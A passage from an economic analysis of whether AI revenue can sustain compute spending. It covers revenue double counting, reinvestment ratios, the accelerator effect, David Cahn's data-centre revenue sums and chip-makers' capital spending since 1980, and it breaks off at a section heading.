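# Semiconductor and Telecom Investment Cycles as Evidence on Whether AI Revenue Can Sustain Compute Spending

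## The question and the companies involved

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved largely because developers have trained and run their models on fast-growing amounts of computing capacity, or "compute". *AI scaling*, an overview by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that more compute, power and data have consistently brought better performance. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip designer Nvidia, has estimated that one gigawatt of data-centre capacity, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, can cost as much as $50bn, according to the news outlet The Information.

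The money for compute can come from customers, who buy AI products at prices that cover the cost of the machines, or from investors (shareholders, lenders and parent companies), who pay now because they expect customers to pay later. AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train the most capable models, need both. Their planned deployments cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, well beyond their current profits, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). The question is whether customer revenue can grow fast enough to sustain the spending, and what happens to AI progress if it cannot.

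### The feedback loop

Revenue affects the pace of AI progress as well as shareholders' returns. In *An update on AI's most important number*, Epoch AI researchers You and Bye (2026) describe a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, revenue buys more compute, and more compute makes better AI. Any of these steps could fail.

Better models bring in more revenue only if their new abilities open up uses that people will pay for. OpenAI earned about $28m in 2022. After ChatGPT launched, the company's revenue reached an annual rate of $1bn in 2023, and growth then slowed to threefold in 2024. Coding agents, programs that write and test software largely on their own, set off another burst of growth from late 2025. You and Bye leave open whether each new level of ability starts its own wave of adoption or the whole AI market will become saturated. If it does, further improvements in the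 models will bring in less and less extra revenue.

AI labs can fund compute by paying for it out of sales or by using fast sales growth to persuade investors to pay for machines in advance. Anthropic took the second route in November 2025, when it announced $50bn of American infrastructure while its annualized sales were below $9bn. Epoch AI has since identified nearly $50bn of debt behind that plan. Lenders agreed to much of it before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026, so they were betting on future revenue. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. But Anthropic's sales soared, so its case is weak evidence about how lenders would treat a lab whose sales stalled.

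The last step, from compute to better models, requires that the labs get the compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The five best-supplied developers together probably had less than half. Much of the rest runs other things, such as the systems that choose what people see on Instagram, and businesses outside the loop pay for it. The labs can therefore grow faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share. In Epoch AI's illustration, two labs start with 20% of the world's compute. If theirs quadruples every year while the world's triples, they hold about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the world total.

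### One customer's dollar

*Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reported that Anthropic spent $9.9bn on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against revenue of $17bn. At that rate, when a software firm pays Anthropic one dollar to use its AI model, Claude, about 58 cents goes to the companies that supply the compute. Most of these are cloud companies, since Anthropic and OpenAI mainly rent their compute. The biggest are Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet (Google's parent). They are known as hyperscalers, the largest owners of cloud services and data centres. Meta also counts as a hyperscaler, as does Oracle in some lists. Smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, known as neoclouds, rent out AI chips that they have often bought with debt.

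The cloud company has already paid for its buildings and machines, and the 58 cents helps to recover that money. Servers account for about 60% of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If the cloud company sold the capacity at cost, about 35 of the 58 cents would pay for servers, and most of that would go to a chip designer. Nvidia is the largest such designer, and Epoch AI estimates that hyperscalers account for around half of the revenue from its flagship AI chips.

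Nvidia pays contract manufacturers, mainly TSMC of Taiwan, to make its chips, and it buys high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. This memory now makes up 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. The table traces the dollar by assuming, for simplicity, that the chip designer receives the whole 35 cents and spends a quarter of its revenue on components.

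| Company | Revenue it records |
|---|---|
| AI lab | $1.00 |
| Cloud company | $0.58 |
| Chip designer | $0.35 |
| Memory makers | $0.06 |
| Chip factory and other component suppliers | $0.03 |
| Sum of all revenue | $2.02 |
| Money the customer paid | $1.00 |

Every company in the table reports its revenue honestly, but adding the figures together overstates AI revenue because the total is twice what the customer paid. If the software firm builds Claude into its own product and sells that product, the total rises again.

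*Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, which estimates what businesses spend on AI, subtracts $11bn for revenue counted by both Microsoft and OpenAI, and $7bn for revenue counted by both Anthropic and the cloud arms of Amazon and Google. Without these subtractions, its narrow total of $63.2bn would be $81.2bn, more than a quarter higher. The $7bn is an assumption that no company has confirmed. The labs' own figures are not directly comparable either, because when a customer buys through a cloud platform, OpenAI records only its share of the sale while Anthropic records the full price, as You and Bye point out. They cite an estimate by the research firm Exponential View that generative AI as a whole was earning about $175bn a year in June 2026, with duplicates removed.

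On the cost side, adding the labs' computing bills to the cloud companies' spending on data centres also counts much of the same hardware twice, because the labs' rent repays the cloud companies for servers they have already bought.

Circular deals are a separate problem. In these deals, known as vendor financing, a supplier lends to or invests in the customers who buy its equipment. Quartz reports that Microsoft and Nvidia have both invested in Anthropic, which runs on Microsoft's cloud and uses Nvidia's chips. Fortune (2025) reports that the neocloud Lambda borrowed against the value of Nvidia chips to buy those chips, then rented some of them back to Nvidia. Removing duplicates does not help here, because the customer's money may have come from the supplier. The only remedy is to find out where each customer got its money.

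### The accounting terms

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as factories, cables, data centres and servers. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre requires $38bn of capex up front and then costs $0.9bn a year to run. This estimate is somewhat below Huang's upper figure.

The reinvestment ratio is an industry's capital expenditure divided by its revenue in the same year. Trade sources often call it capital intensity. An industry that sells $200bn of goods and spends $40bn on new plant has a ratio of 20%. Anthropic's 58% is instead its compute spending as a share of revenue. Most of that spending is rent, and the capital expenditure behind it appears in other companies' accounts.

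Operating cash flow is the cash a business brings in before spending on long-lived assets. Free cash flow is what remains after subtracting that spending, which is called capital expenditure. Amazon's operating cash flow rose 30% to $148.5bn in the year to March 2026, but its free cash flow fell from about $26bn to $1.2bn because it spent nearly all of that cash on new assets (The Next Web, 2026).

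Profit can look healthy during heavy investment because accountants spread the cost of an asset over its useful life, while the buyer pays in full at once. A $60,000 server with a useful life of six years reduces profit by $10,000 a year. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle could therefore all be increasingly profitable in early 2026 even though, on Epoch AI's fitted trend, their combined capital expenditure would overtake their operating cash flow around the third quarter of that year.

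Run-rate revenue is recent revenue, usually one month's, scaled up to a full year. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of about $9bn but took in about $4.5bn during the year, according to the near-final figures that Epoch AI uses. For a company growing that fast, the run rate is the better guide to its current size. It is a poor guide to how long the income will last, because much of Anthropic's revenue comes from pay-as-you-go use without long-term contracts. The company acknowledged this in a filing quoted in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

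Lead time is the delay between deciding to build capacity and being able to use it. In May 2025 CoreWeave needed about three months just to install hardware after delivery, though it had cut this to weeks by the end of the year. Finding the finance and putting up the buildings can take years. Labs therefore often buy capacity before they know how much their customers will want (Axios, *AI's compute wars*, 2026). They lose their margin if they buy too much and turn customers away if they buy too little. By the end of September 2026 Anthropic had promised to spend about $895bn on compute and infrastructure, some of it as late as 2045, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Its customers have made no promise of comparable length. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) treats this mismatch as the main threat to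 Anthropic's margins if demand slows.

### Why chips and telecom

Like AI companies, chip-makers and telecom carriers had to build expensive capacity long before they could sell its output. For decades, chip-makers have paid for new factories largely out of revenue from the previous generation of chips. They built too much in some years and too little in others, but the industry kept growing. American telecom carriers of the late 1990s instead raised outside money, mostly debt, to lay fibre-optic cable for traffic they expected. Their revenue did not catch up with their debts in time, and many went bankrupt.

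The AI build-out has features of both. Like the chip-makers, hyperscalers have paid for most of their data centres with cash from established businesses. But much of that cash came from advertising, shopping and ordinary cloud services, so it is weak evidence of demand for AI. Hyperscalers are also relying more on investors. Five of them had raised $255bn in shares and bonds by June 2026, more than twice the total for all of 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026).

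The evidence on Anthropic is just as mixed. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company has raised $141bn, still held $131bn of it in October 2026, and had positive cash flow of $3.9bn in the first half of the year. That is a stronger balance sheet than a typical telecom carrier had in 1999, but Anthropic's $895bn of commitments is harder to distinguish from what the carriers did.

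### Three different falls

An AI crash may mean a fall in share prices, capital spending or installed compute (the total AI computing capacity in service). These can happen separately, and only some of them would slow AI progress.

A share price falls when investors lower their expectations of a company's future profits, even if the company has lost no cash and its customers have cancelled no orders. Nvidia's shares fell 8% in the month to mid-June 2026 despite excellent quarterly results. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (2026) attributed the drop to fear that Nvidia's biggest customers would run into financing limits. Lower share prices can reduce capital spending because a company raises less money from each share it sells, but a company with plenty of operating cash flow can keep spending for some time despite a lower share price.

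A fall in capital spending means that companies add less new capacity than they did the year before. The total still grows. By the end of 2025 chip designers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 model that serves as the usual unit, and about 13 million of those were sold in 2025 alone, going by Epoch AI's estimate that the stock tripled that year. Suppose buyers had then halved their spending in 2026. Chips become roughly 30% more cost-effective each year, so half the money would have bought nearly 9 million more. The stock would have grown by over 40% in a year of collapsing investment, less whatever owners retired. (Nothing of the kind happened: the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.)

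Installed compute would fall only if owners switched off old machines faster than new ones arrived, and they have little reason to do so. Even spread over ten years, the $38bn cost of a one-gigawatt data centre comes to $3.8bn a year, more than four times the annual running cost of $0.9bn. An owner who can no longer recover the purchase price still does better to keep the machines on, as long as the rent covers the running cost. If the owner goes bankrupt, the creditors can sell the site to a buyer who pays less for it and can therefore charge lower rent.

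A single lab can lose compute much more easily than the world can, because it rents its chips. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom, which supplies the chip systems that Anthropic leases, has agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses on one such lease. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment. Either way, another customer could still use the chips, while Anthropic would have fewer for training its next model.

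## How revenue, reinvestment and outside money set the growth of compute

Owners of data centres add to installed compute whenever they buy more than they retire. How much they can buy depends on how much money they have and what compute costs. Two equations tie these together:

*Investment = reinvested share × revenue + outside money*

*Installed compute = last year's installed compute − retirements + investment ÷ price of compute*

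Investment here means one year's capital expenditure. Outside money is what shareholders, lenders and parent companies put in during the year, less what the companies pay back. The price of compute includes the chips, the building and the power equipment.

If an industry with $100bn of revenue reinvests $30bn of it and raises another $70bn from investors for capital expenditure, its reinvested share is 30%. Its reinvestment ratio, which counts all capital expenditure whoever funds it, is 100%.

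### Growth with and without investors

Suppose this industry has no investors and always reinvests 30% of its revenue. If revenue doubles every year, from $100bn to $200bn to $400bn, investment doubles too, from $30bn to $60bn to $120bn. With a constant share and no outside money, spending can grow only as fast as revenue. The same limit applies to the computing bill of a lab that rents its machines. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year from $433m in 2023. To sustain that rate while spending a constant share of revenue on compute, Anthropic would need its revenue to quadruple every year too.

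The industry could also reinvest a larger share of its revenue. If it raises that share from 30% to 60% in the year when revenue doubles to $400bn, investment quadruples from $60bn to $240bn. The next year, revenue doubles again to $800bn, but investment also only doubles, to $480bn. Raising the share therefore increases the level of spending permanently but speeds up its growth for only one year. The industry can't double the share again, because that would take it past 100% of revenue. Without outside investors, spending is limited to the industry's operating cash flow, which is less than its revenue.

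Investors can raise that ceiling, but only by putting in more each year. In the example with $70bn of outside money, total investment was $100bn. If revenue doubles, investors must supply $140bn for total investment to double too. If they supply nothing, total investment falls 40% to $60bn, even though revenue has doubled.

The amount of new compute bought each year equals spending divided by the price of compute. If spending doubles and a dollar buys 30% more compute than it did a year earlier, buyers get 2 × 1.3 = 2.6 times as much new compute. With flat spending, they would still get 1.3 times as much. When purchases grow by the same factor for several years, installed compute eventually grows by roughly that factor too, because the newest purchases make up most of the total. At 2.6-fold annual growth with no retirements, about three-fifths of the compute in service is less than a year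 old.

The multiplication is only approximate, since buildings and transformers do not improve the way chips do. If servers make up 60% of the cost of a unit of compute and the other 40% stays the same, a 30% improvement in chips yields only about 16% more compute per dollar. Newer chips usually also do more computing per watt, which spreads the cost of the building over more compute and brings the gain closer to 30%.

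### The accelerator effect

How much companies invest depends on expected demand as well as the money available. A company that expects to sell more needs more equipment, so investment can fall when sales growth slows, even while sales are still rising.

A hypothetical industry needs capital worth twice its yearly revenue, and its equipment wears out at 20% a year. Each year it must replace the worn-out equipment and add enough to serve new customers.

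| Year | Revenue | Capital needed | Replacement | Expansion | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 | | | |
| 1 | 160 | 320 | 40 | 120 | 160 |
| 2 | 192 | 384 | 64 | 64 | 128 |
| 3 | 192 | 384 | 77 | 0 | 77 |

Revenue grows 60% in the first year and 20% in the second. Investment falls by a fifth between those years, from 160 to 128, even though demand never falls. Revenue would have had to grow 30% in year 2 to keep investment at 160. In year 3 revenue stops growing, and investment drops to less than half its year 1 level.

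Economists call this the accelerator effect, and *Business Acceleration and the Law of Demand* (Clark, 1917) is an early account of it. It affects equipment makers most. A cloud company whose growth slows from 60% to 20% is still growing, but its chip supplier's sales may shrink.

The effect also explains why fast-growing industries depend on investors. If *k* is the capital needed per dollar of revenue, *d* the fraction that wears out each year and *g* the growth of revenue, the industry must spend *k*(*g* + *d*) ÷ (1 + *g*) of its revenue on equipment. In the example, this share is 100% at 60% growth, 67% at 20% growth and 40% at no growth. An industry that spends all its revenue on equipment needs outside money to pay its staff. But the share will fall once growth slows, so a very high reinvestment ratio is not by itself a sign of overbuilding.

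Investment swings more when equipment lasts longer. In the example, investment would fall by 31% in year 2 if 10% of the capital wore out each year, but by only 9% if a third wore out, because replacement would make up much more of the orders. By this arithmetic, a given slowdown reduces sales of long-lived telecom cable by a larger percentage than sales of AI servers, provided that the servers' owners replace them.

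A shortage can delay the fall in sales. Suppose suppliers could deliver only 120 of the 160 machines that buyers wanted in year 1. The industry would enter year 2 short of machines and would order 160 despite its slower growth, so suppliers' sales would rise by a third. AI may have been in this position in early 2026. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), three Bank of Italy economists, concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* that AI data centres were running at about full capacity. In such a market, chip sales can rise because buyers are still catching up, even if demand has already begun to slow.

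The example also assumes that the capital needed per dollar of revenue stays constant. Cheaper chips reduce that amount, unless lower prices attract enough extra use to offset the reduction.

### The revenue that pays for a data centre

None of this settles whether the equipment is worth buying. For that, revenue has to cover the wear on the equipment (depreciation), a return for whoever put up the money, the running costs, and the margin of the company that sells the final product:

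*Required yearly revenue = (depreciation + return on capital + running costs) ÷ (1 − seller's margin)*

As given earlier, a hyperscaler's one-gigawatt data centre costs $38bn up front and $0.9bn a year to run. Epoch AI converts the up-front cost into a fixed yearly charge over the life of each asset, which covers depreciation and the return on capital much as a mortgage payment covers principal and interest. The charge is 24% of the purchase price for servers and networks and 13% for the building, because the building lasts longer.

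Epoch AI's total is $8.5bn a year. A split of the $38bn into about $24bn for servers and networks and $14bn for everything else reproduces it:

- servers and networks: $24bn × 0.24 = $5.8bn
- building and power equipment: $14bn × 0.13 = $1.8bn
- running costs: $0.9bn

A cloud company that rented out the whole site for $8.5bn a year would therefore cover its costs and earn an ordinary return. The AI lab renting it has to take in more than that from its customers, because it also pays researchers and hopes to make a profit. If the lab keeps a 50% margin after paying for compute, it needs $17bn a year from customers for each gigawatt.

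Most of this depends on how long the servers earn money, which Epoch AI varies in its model:

| Useful life of servers and networks | Yearly cost of one gigawatt | Revenue needed at a 50% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $13bn | $26bn |
| Epoch AI's main estimate | $8.5bn | $17bn |
| 7 years | $7bn | $14bn |

Cutting the useful life from seven years to three nearly doubles the revenue that the same building and machines must bring in. The seller's margin matters less within the range that labs report. At Anthropic's 58%, $8.5bn of compute corresponds to about $15bn of revenue. The construction cost is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates $44bn per gigawatt of server power, including $30bn for IT hardware. At the same yearly charges, that estimate raises the cost to about $9.9bn and the required revenue to about $20bn.

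The owner pays nearly all of this cost whether or not anyone uses the machines, so if customers rent only half the capacity, each hour sold must earn almost twice as much to cover it as it would at full capacity.

Carpinelli and colleagues are far more optimistic. They price a rack of 72 Nvidia chips at about $4.5m, including its share of the land, building and cooling. Cloud companies quoted annual rents of $6.6m to $10.1m for such a rack, which costs about $0.2m a year to run. A fully rented rack would pay for itself in about a year, so a short useful life would hardly matter.

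Whether a one-year payback is realistic depends on what customers actually pay. In Epoch AI's model the yearly cost is 22% of the up-front cost, or about $1m for a $4.5m rack. The quoted rents are more than six times that. Carpinelli and colleagues note that large customers negotiate their own contracts, so the labs, which rent the most, are unlikely to pay the quoted price. Cloud revenue does not fit a one-year payback either. The three largest clouds had revenue of about $350bn over four quarters and were growing at well above 20% a year. If growth was 30%, their revenue rose by about $80bn from the year before. Large technology companies spent $245bn on capital equipment in 2024. The comparison is loose because the $245bn includes companies such as Meta that build mostly for themselves, but a payback period of several years fits these figures better than one year.

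### Cahn's 600-billion-dollar question

In 2023 David Cahn of the venture-capital firm Sequoia did a rougher version of this calculation for the whole industry, and it has framed much of the argument about AI spending since. *AI's $200B Question* started from Nvidia's sales of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, which Cahn expected to reach a yearly rate of $50bn. He doubled this to cover the cost of running the chips in a data centre, then doubled it again so that the business using the chips could earn a 50% margin. This meant the chips would need to bring in $200bn of revenue. His estimate of actual AI revenue was $125bn lower, even with deliberately generous guesses such as $10bn each for Google, Microsoft, Meta and Apple.

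By June 2024 Nvidia's sales had tripled. Sequoia's *AI's $600B Question* repeated the calculation with the new figure, and the gap had grown to $500bn.

Cahn's $600bn is the revenue that one year's purchases must earn over their whole life. *AI Capex Arms Race* (Dubach, 2026) instead quotes it as revenue that the industry needs every year. The yearly requirement would equal Cahn's total only if the industry had spent the same amount every year for as long as the chips last. With five-year chips, five generations would then be in service at once, and each would need to earn a fifth of its total that year. While spending is growing fast, the yearly requirement is much smaller than Cahn's number.

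Cahn's shortcut holds up fairly well if its result is read as lifetime revenue. By his method, a $38bn data centre must earn $76bn over its life, or about $15bn a year for five years, compared with the $17bn a year calculated from Epoch AI's costs. Leaving out the return on capital makes his estimate too low, but recovering the entire cost of the building from the first set of servers makes it too high, so the two errors partly cancel. Cahn assumes that GPUs are half the total cost, and notes that Nvidia gave the same proportion in an investor presentation in October 2023.

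#### The objections

Some critics compared GPUs to railways, which investors built before there was traffic to fill them. Cahn agreed that the infrastructure would prove useful but doubted that its owners would profit. A railway between two cities has few rivals on its route, but anyone can buy GPUs and rent them out by the hour, so he expected competition to push rents down towards running costs. If rents fell that far, the owner of a one-gigawatt site would take in only $0.9bn of the $8.5bn it needs each year. Chips also lose value faster than track. Nvidia's next chip at the time, the B100, offered 2.5 times the performance for 25% more money, or twice the performance per dollar. Cahn expected investors to take the losses while start-ups gained from cheap compute.

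Guido Appenzeller of Andreessen Horowitz, another venture-capital firm, denied that there was a gap. According to Ben's Bites' *a16z investor*, a newsletter item on the dispute, he argued that AI would become part of every product that contains software, so the industry could spread $50bn of GPUs over the $5tn that the world spends on information technology, or 1% of the total. Nvidia's data-centre sales now run at more than $400bn a year, over 8% of that $5tn, so the argument now holds only if AI takes a sizeable part of the world's technology budget or enlarges it. Neither firm was neutral, since Andreessen Horowitz was buying GPUs to rent to start-ups, The Information reported, and Sequoia had led roughly two dozen AI investments.

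A better objection is that Cahn counts every GPU as a cost of AI products, although advertisers pay for many of them. The industry therefore needs less AI revenue than Cahn estimates, but how much less is hard to know because the hyperscalers do not report their AI income separately.

Events since 2024 have partly contradicted Cahn. He wrote then that the GPU shortage had largely ended and that buyers were stockpiling, but in early 2026 the data centres were full. Revenue has also grown far more than he expected.

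#### The sum with 2026 inputs

In July 2026, Cahn's *AI's $1.5T Question* updated the figure to $1.5tn. The original method gives this figure, and so does doubling the roughly $750bn that forecasters expected hyperscalers to spend on data centres in 2026. Cahn thinks Anthropic's growth and AI coding have made it clearer how the spending could pay off, but that the industry needs another advance on that scale to justify the numbers.

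The total is higher with newer sales figures. Nvidia reported $107.6bn of data-centre revenue for the quarter to 25 October 2026, a yearly rate of $430bn. Doubling that twice gives $1.7tn. Cahn himself uses Nvidia's fourth-quarter forecast, which is $130bn for the whole company. That quarter has an extra week, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Forecasts $130 Billion in Fourth-Quarter Revenue, Plus or Minus 3%* (2026). If data centres remain at 93% of sales, the forecast implies about $1.8tn after adjusting for the extra week.

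| Date of inputs | Nvidia's yearly sales rate implied | Lifetime revenue needed |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | $50bn | $200bn |
| June 2024 | $150bn | $600bn |
| June 2025 | $210bn | $840bn |
| July 2026 | $375bn | $1.5tn |
| October 2026 | $430bn | $1.7tn |

Cahn now expects his GPU method to underestimate the revenue needed. It leaves out the chips that Google and others design for themselves, and rising memory prices and construction costs have sharply increased the revenue needed per gigawatt.

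The consultancy Bain calculated in September 2025 that AI companies' annual revenue would fall $800bn short of what they needed in 2030, according to *Lifespan of AI Chips*, a post from Princeton's technology-policy centre, CITP. Dubach gives Bain's figures as $2tn needed and $1.2tn earned, even with the most aggressive adoption.

Dubach also divides AI revenue by AI capital expenditure in the same year. He gets 0.15 for 2025 and perhaps 0.25 for 2026, and sees no sustainable business at that level. But the ratio is bound to be low while spending grows quickly, because most of the equipment bought that year has barely begun to earn revenue. Suppose investment doubles every year, and each year's equipment starts earning a year later and brings in $17bn a year for every $38bn invested, as worked out above, for five years. Everyone would earn a fair return, yet the ratio would be only about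 0.43. AI's ratio has been lower than that, but it may be closer than Dubach expected. He forecast AI revenue of $80bn to $120bn for 2026, and by June the industry was already earning at a rate of about $175bn a year. That is 0.39 of his $450bn figure for AI capital expenditure, or 0.23 of the full $750bn of hyperscaler spending.

Cahn's totals give a similar result when spread over the life of the chips. If chips last five years, those bought from 2023 to 2025 need to earn about $330bn a year, and those bought in 2026 add another $300bn. These figures are somewhat too high, because Cahn uses sales rates from late in each year rather than the year's actual sales. On these figures, the June 2026 revenue rate of $175bn a year covered a little over half of what the earlier chips required. To cover all the chips bought through 2026, revenue would have to reach roughly $630bn a year, about 3.6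 times the June rate, by the time the last of them is in service. If chips lasted seven years, about $450bn would be enough. Any spending in 2027 adds to the revenue required.

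## Chip-makers' capital spending since 1980

Chip-makers have kept their capital spending in rough proportion to their sales for more than four decades. Jewell (2023), in *Semiconductor CapEx down in 2023*, put the industry's capital spending since 1980 at an average of 23% of sales. The ratio has ranged from 12% to 34% in single years. The five-year average, which smooths out booms and slumps, has stayed between 18% and 29%.

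The five-year average peaked at 28% in 1985, fell for nine years, and then climbed to 29% in 2000. It then fell for twelve years to its low of 18% in 2012, and was back at 27% by 2022. The 1985 and 2000 peaks each came within a year of the worst fall in sales recorded up to that time, 17% in 1985 and 32% in 2001.

The ratio of capital spending to sales also rises when sales collapse, so a high ratio does not always mean heavy spending. Suppose an industry sells $100bn of chips and spends $25bn on factories. If sales fall by 32% and companies cut spending by a fifth, the ratio rises from 25% to 29%. Something like this happened in 2001 and 2002, when sales fell much faster than companies could cut spending.

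### What the ratio counts

Jewell's consultancy, Semiconductor Intelligence, compiles the series. It takes most of the spending figures from the market-research firm IC Insights and the sales figures from World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), the industry's statistical body. It estimates the figures for the latest years itself, largely from company statements.

The spending figures cover companies that own factories, including foundries such as TSMC, which make chips to other companies' designs, and integrated manufacturers such as Intel, which make their own. TechInsights' *Semiconductor CAPEX Forecast* (2026) makes the same division. Chip designers without factories, such as Nvidia, count toward sales but not spending. When Nvidia sells a chip that TSMC made, the sale counts once, at Nvidia's price, and the factory's cost counts once, in TSMC's capital expenditure. The series therefore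 avoids the double counting that inflates totals of AI revenue.

The worldwide ratio of capital spending to sales is less useful for judging a single company or country. The *2024 Factbook* from SIA, the American industry's trade association, puts the capital spending of American chip companies at 10% to 15% of sales over twenty years. That is well below the world average, partly because many American designers have TSMC and other foundries make their chips. TSMC's ratio was about 30% in the third quarter of 2026.

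### The downturns and the recoveries

*Cyclical History of the Semiconductor Industry* (Hutcheson, 2026) counts 14 downturns since the market for integrated circuits emerged in 1963. Chip sales fell 8% on average, while sales of chip-making equipment fell 20%. The accelerator effect predicts this larger swing in equipment sales.

The table lists the main downturns since 1980.

| Downturn | Change in chip sales | Change in capital spending | Time for spending to regain its peak |
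|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | −17% | Double-digit cuts in 1985–86 | About 4 years |
| 1996–98 | −9% in 1996, −8% in 1998 | Double-digit cuts in 1997–98 | About 4 years |
| 2001 | −32% | Double-digit cuts in 2001–02 | Roughly a decade |
| 2008–09 | −3%, then −9% | Double-digit cuts in 2008–09 | About 4 years |
| 2019 | −12% | Small cut | 3 years at most |
| 2023 | −8% | About −14% by 2024 | About 4 years |

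The recovery times are approximate, and some rely on spending estimates made by multiplying the ratio by chip sales. These estimates show a slow recovery from the 2001 downturn. From 1996 to 2000, chip sales averaged about $150bn a year and the ratio was 29%, so the industry spent about $43bn a year. From 2008 to 2012, sales averaged about $270bn a year, but the ratio had dropped to 18%, so annual spending was only about $49bn. Spending had grown by little more than a tenth while sales had grown by four-fifths.

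Capital spending usually fell after sales growth slowed. Jewell finds that every year since 1984 in which the chip market grew by 20% or more was also a peak for growth in capital spending. Companies cut spending within a year or two of every peak except the one in 1988, after which spending levelled off. They also made double-digit cuts in 1992 and 2012–13 in response to slower sales growth, although neither period brought a slump in sales like those in the table.

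#### The rebound rule

Companies that cut their capital spending usually raised it again quickly. IC Insights' *Semiconductor Industry Capex Forecast to Slump in 2019 and 2020* (2019) reports that every cut between 1983 and 2010 was followed two years later by a rise of at least 45%. The second year after a cut was typically stronger than the first. Most chip-makers waited for four to six quarters of good results before raising their budgets significantly.

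A 45% rise only makes up for a 31% cut. If companies cut spending by 30% two years running, it falls to 49% of its peak, and a 45% rise brings it back to 71%. Investment revived after every slump, as the rule shows, but after 2001 it did not soon return to its previous level.

The pattern broke after the cuts of 2012–13. Spending fell 1% in 2015, when a surge was due, and rose only 4% in 2016. It then surged 41% in 2017, four years after the cuts instead of two. IC Insights took the milder swings as a sign that the industry was maturing. A few companies had also come to dominate, which fits this reading. Jewell expected Samsung, TSMC and Intel to account for about 60% of all capital spending in 2023.

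Spending growth also fell short of 45% in later years. It was 35% in 2021, two years after the 2019 downturn, and 7% in 2025, two years after the 2023 downturn. Hutcheson agrees that the cycles have been calmer since 2010 but warns against assuming that the industry's structure has changed. A dozen quiet years contain only two or three downturns, too few to show whether it has.

### Research spending

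Chip-makers also reinvest through research and development on new chip designs and manufacturing methods. IC Insights found that this spending averaged 14.6% of sales from 1978 to 2019, according to Semiconductor Digest. The figure covers designers without factories, foundries and integrated manufacturers. It leaves out equipment suppliers, universities and government laboratories, so it understates what the world spends on improving chips.

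Capital expenditure takes 23% of sales, and research brings total reinvestment to nearly 38%. Companies generally record research as an operating expense, so their operating cash flow is measured after research spending but before spending on factories.

Chip-makers' research spending has been steadier than their capital spending. In a slump, they keep their engineers and postpone new factories. In 2019, chip sales fell 12% and research's share of sales rose from 13.0% to 14.6%, which implies that companies cut their research budgets by only about 1%. Between 2000 and 2019, the share dropped below its long-run average in just four years (2000, 2010, 2017 and 2018), each time mainly because sales grew fast.

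American chip-makers spent $59.3bn on research and $48.2bn on capital equipment in 2023, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA). Together that was 41% of their $264.6bn in sales. SIA puts the normal rate at roughly 30%.

### Restraint in 2025 and 2026

Chip-makers raised their capital spending by only 7% in 2025, to $166bn, although sales of AI chips rose sharply. *The semiconductor industry is showing restraint amid AI boom* (van Gerven, 2025) cites an estimate by the bank UBS that worldwide capital spending on AI would rise from $225bn in 2024 to $423bn in 2025. Jensen Huang of Nvidia went to a TSMC sports event to press for more capacity, and TSMC agreed to expand, but by less than he wanted.

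The chip market grew 25.6% to $792bn in 2025 (Jewell, 2026, *AI Drives Strong Semiconductor Market in 2025-2026*). The reinvestment ratio was therefore 21%, slightly below its long-run average.

*Semiconductor capex to jump 20 percent in 2026* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that Semiconductor Intelligence expected capital expenditure to grow 20% to $200bn in 2026, still far from a spending boom. The increases would come from a few companies. The memory makers Micron and SK Hynix each planned to raise spending by more than 40%, and TSMC by up to 37%. Most other foundries expected flat or falling budgets, and integrated manufacturers as a group planned to spend 9% less after a steep cut in 2025.

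Companies set these budgets when they expected much lower sales. In December 2025, WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market Approaches USD 1 Trillion in 2026* (2025) forecast chip sales of about $1tn for 2026. A year later, the forecast for 2026 was $1.80tn, according to EconoTimes' *WSTS Sees Global Semiconductor Sales Near $2.6 Trillion in 2027* (2026). That was more than double sales in 2025.

| Year | Chip sales | Capital spending | Reinvestment ratio |
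|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $631bn | $155bn | 25% |
| 2025 | $792bn | $166bn | 21% |
| 2026, as forecast in April | About $1,050bn | $200bn | 19% |
| 2026, with December's sales forecast | $1,803bn | $200bn | 11% |

A ratio of 11% would be lower than in any year of Jewell's series. That figure is probably a little too low, because chip-makers have raised their budgets since April. TSMC, for example, raised its planned spending from $52–56bn to $60–64bn.

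Equipment makes up most of the industry's capital spending, so equipment sales give a rough update of the total. SEMI (2026), the trade association for the chip supply chain, put them at $135bn in 2025. *Global Semiconductor Equipment Billings Rise 45% to Record $48.84 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports sales of $48.8bn in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than a year earlier. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about $175bn, 29% more than in 2025. If capital spending grew at the same rate, it would reach about $215bn, and the reinvestment ratio would be 12%. To reach the usual 23%, chip-makers would have to spend about $415bn.

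#### Why the ratio fell so far

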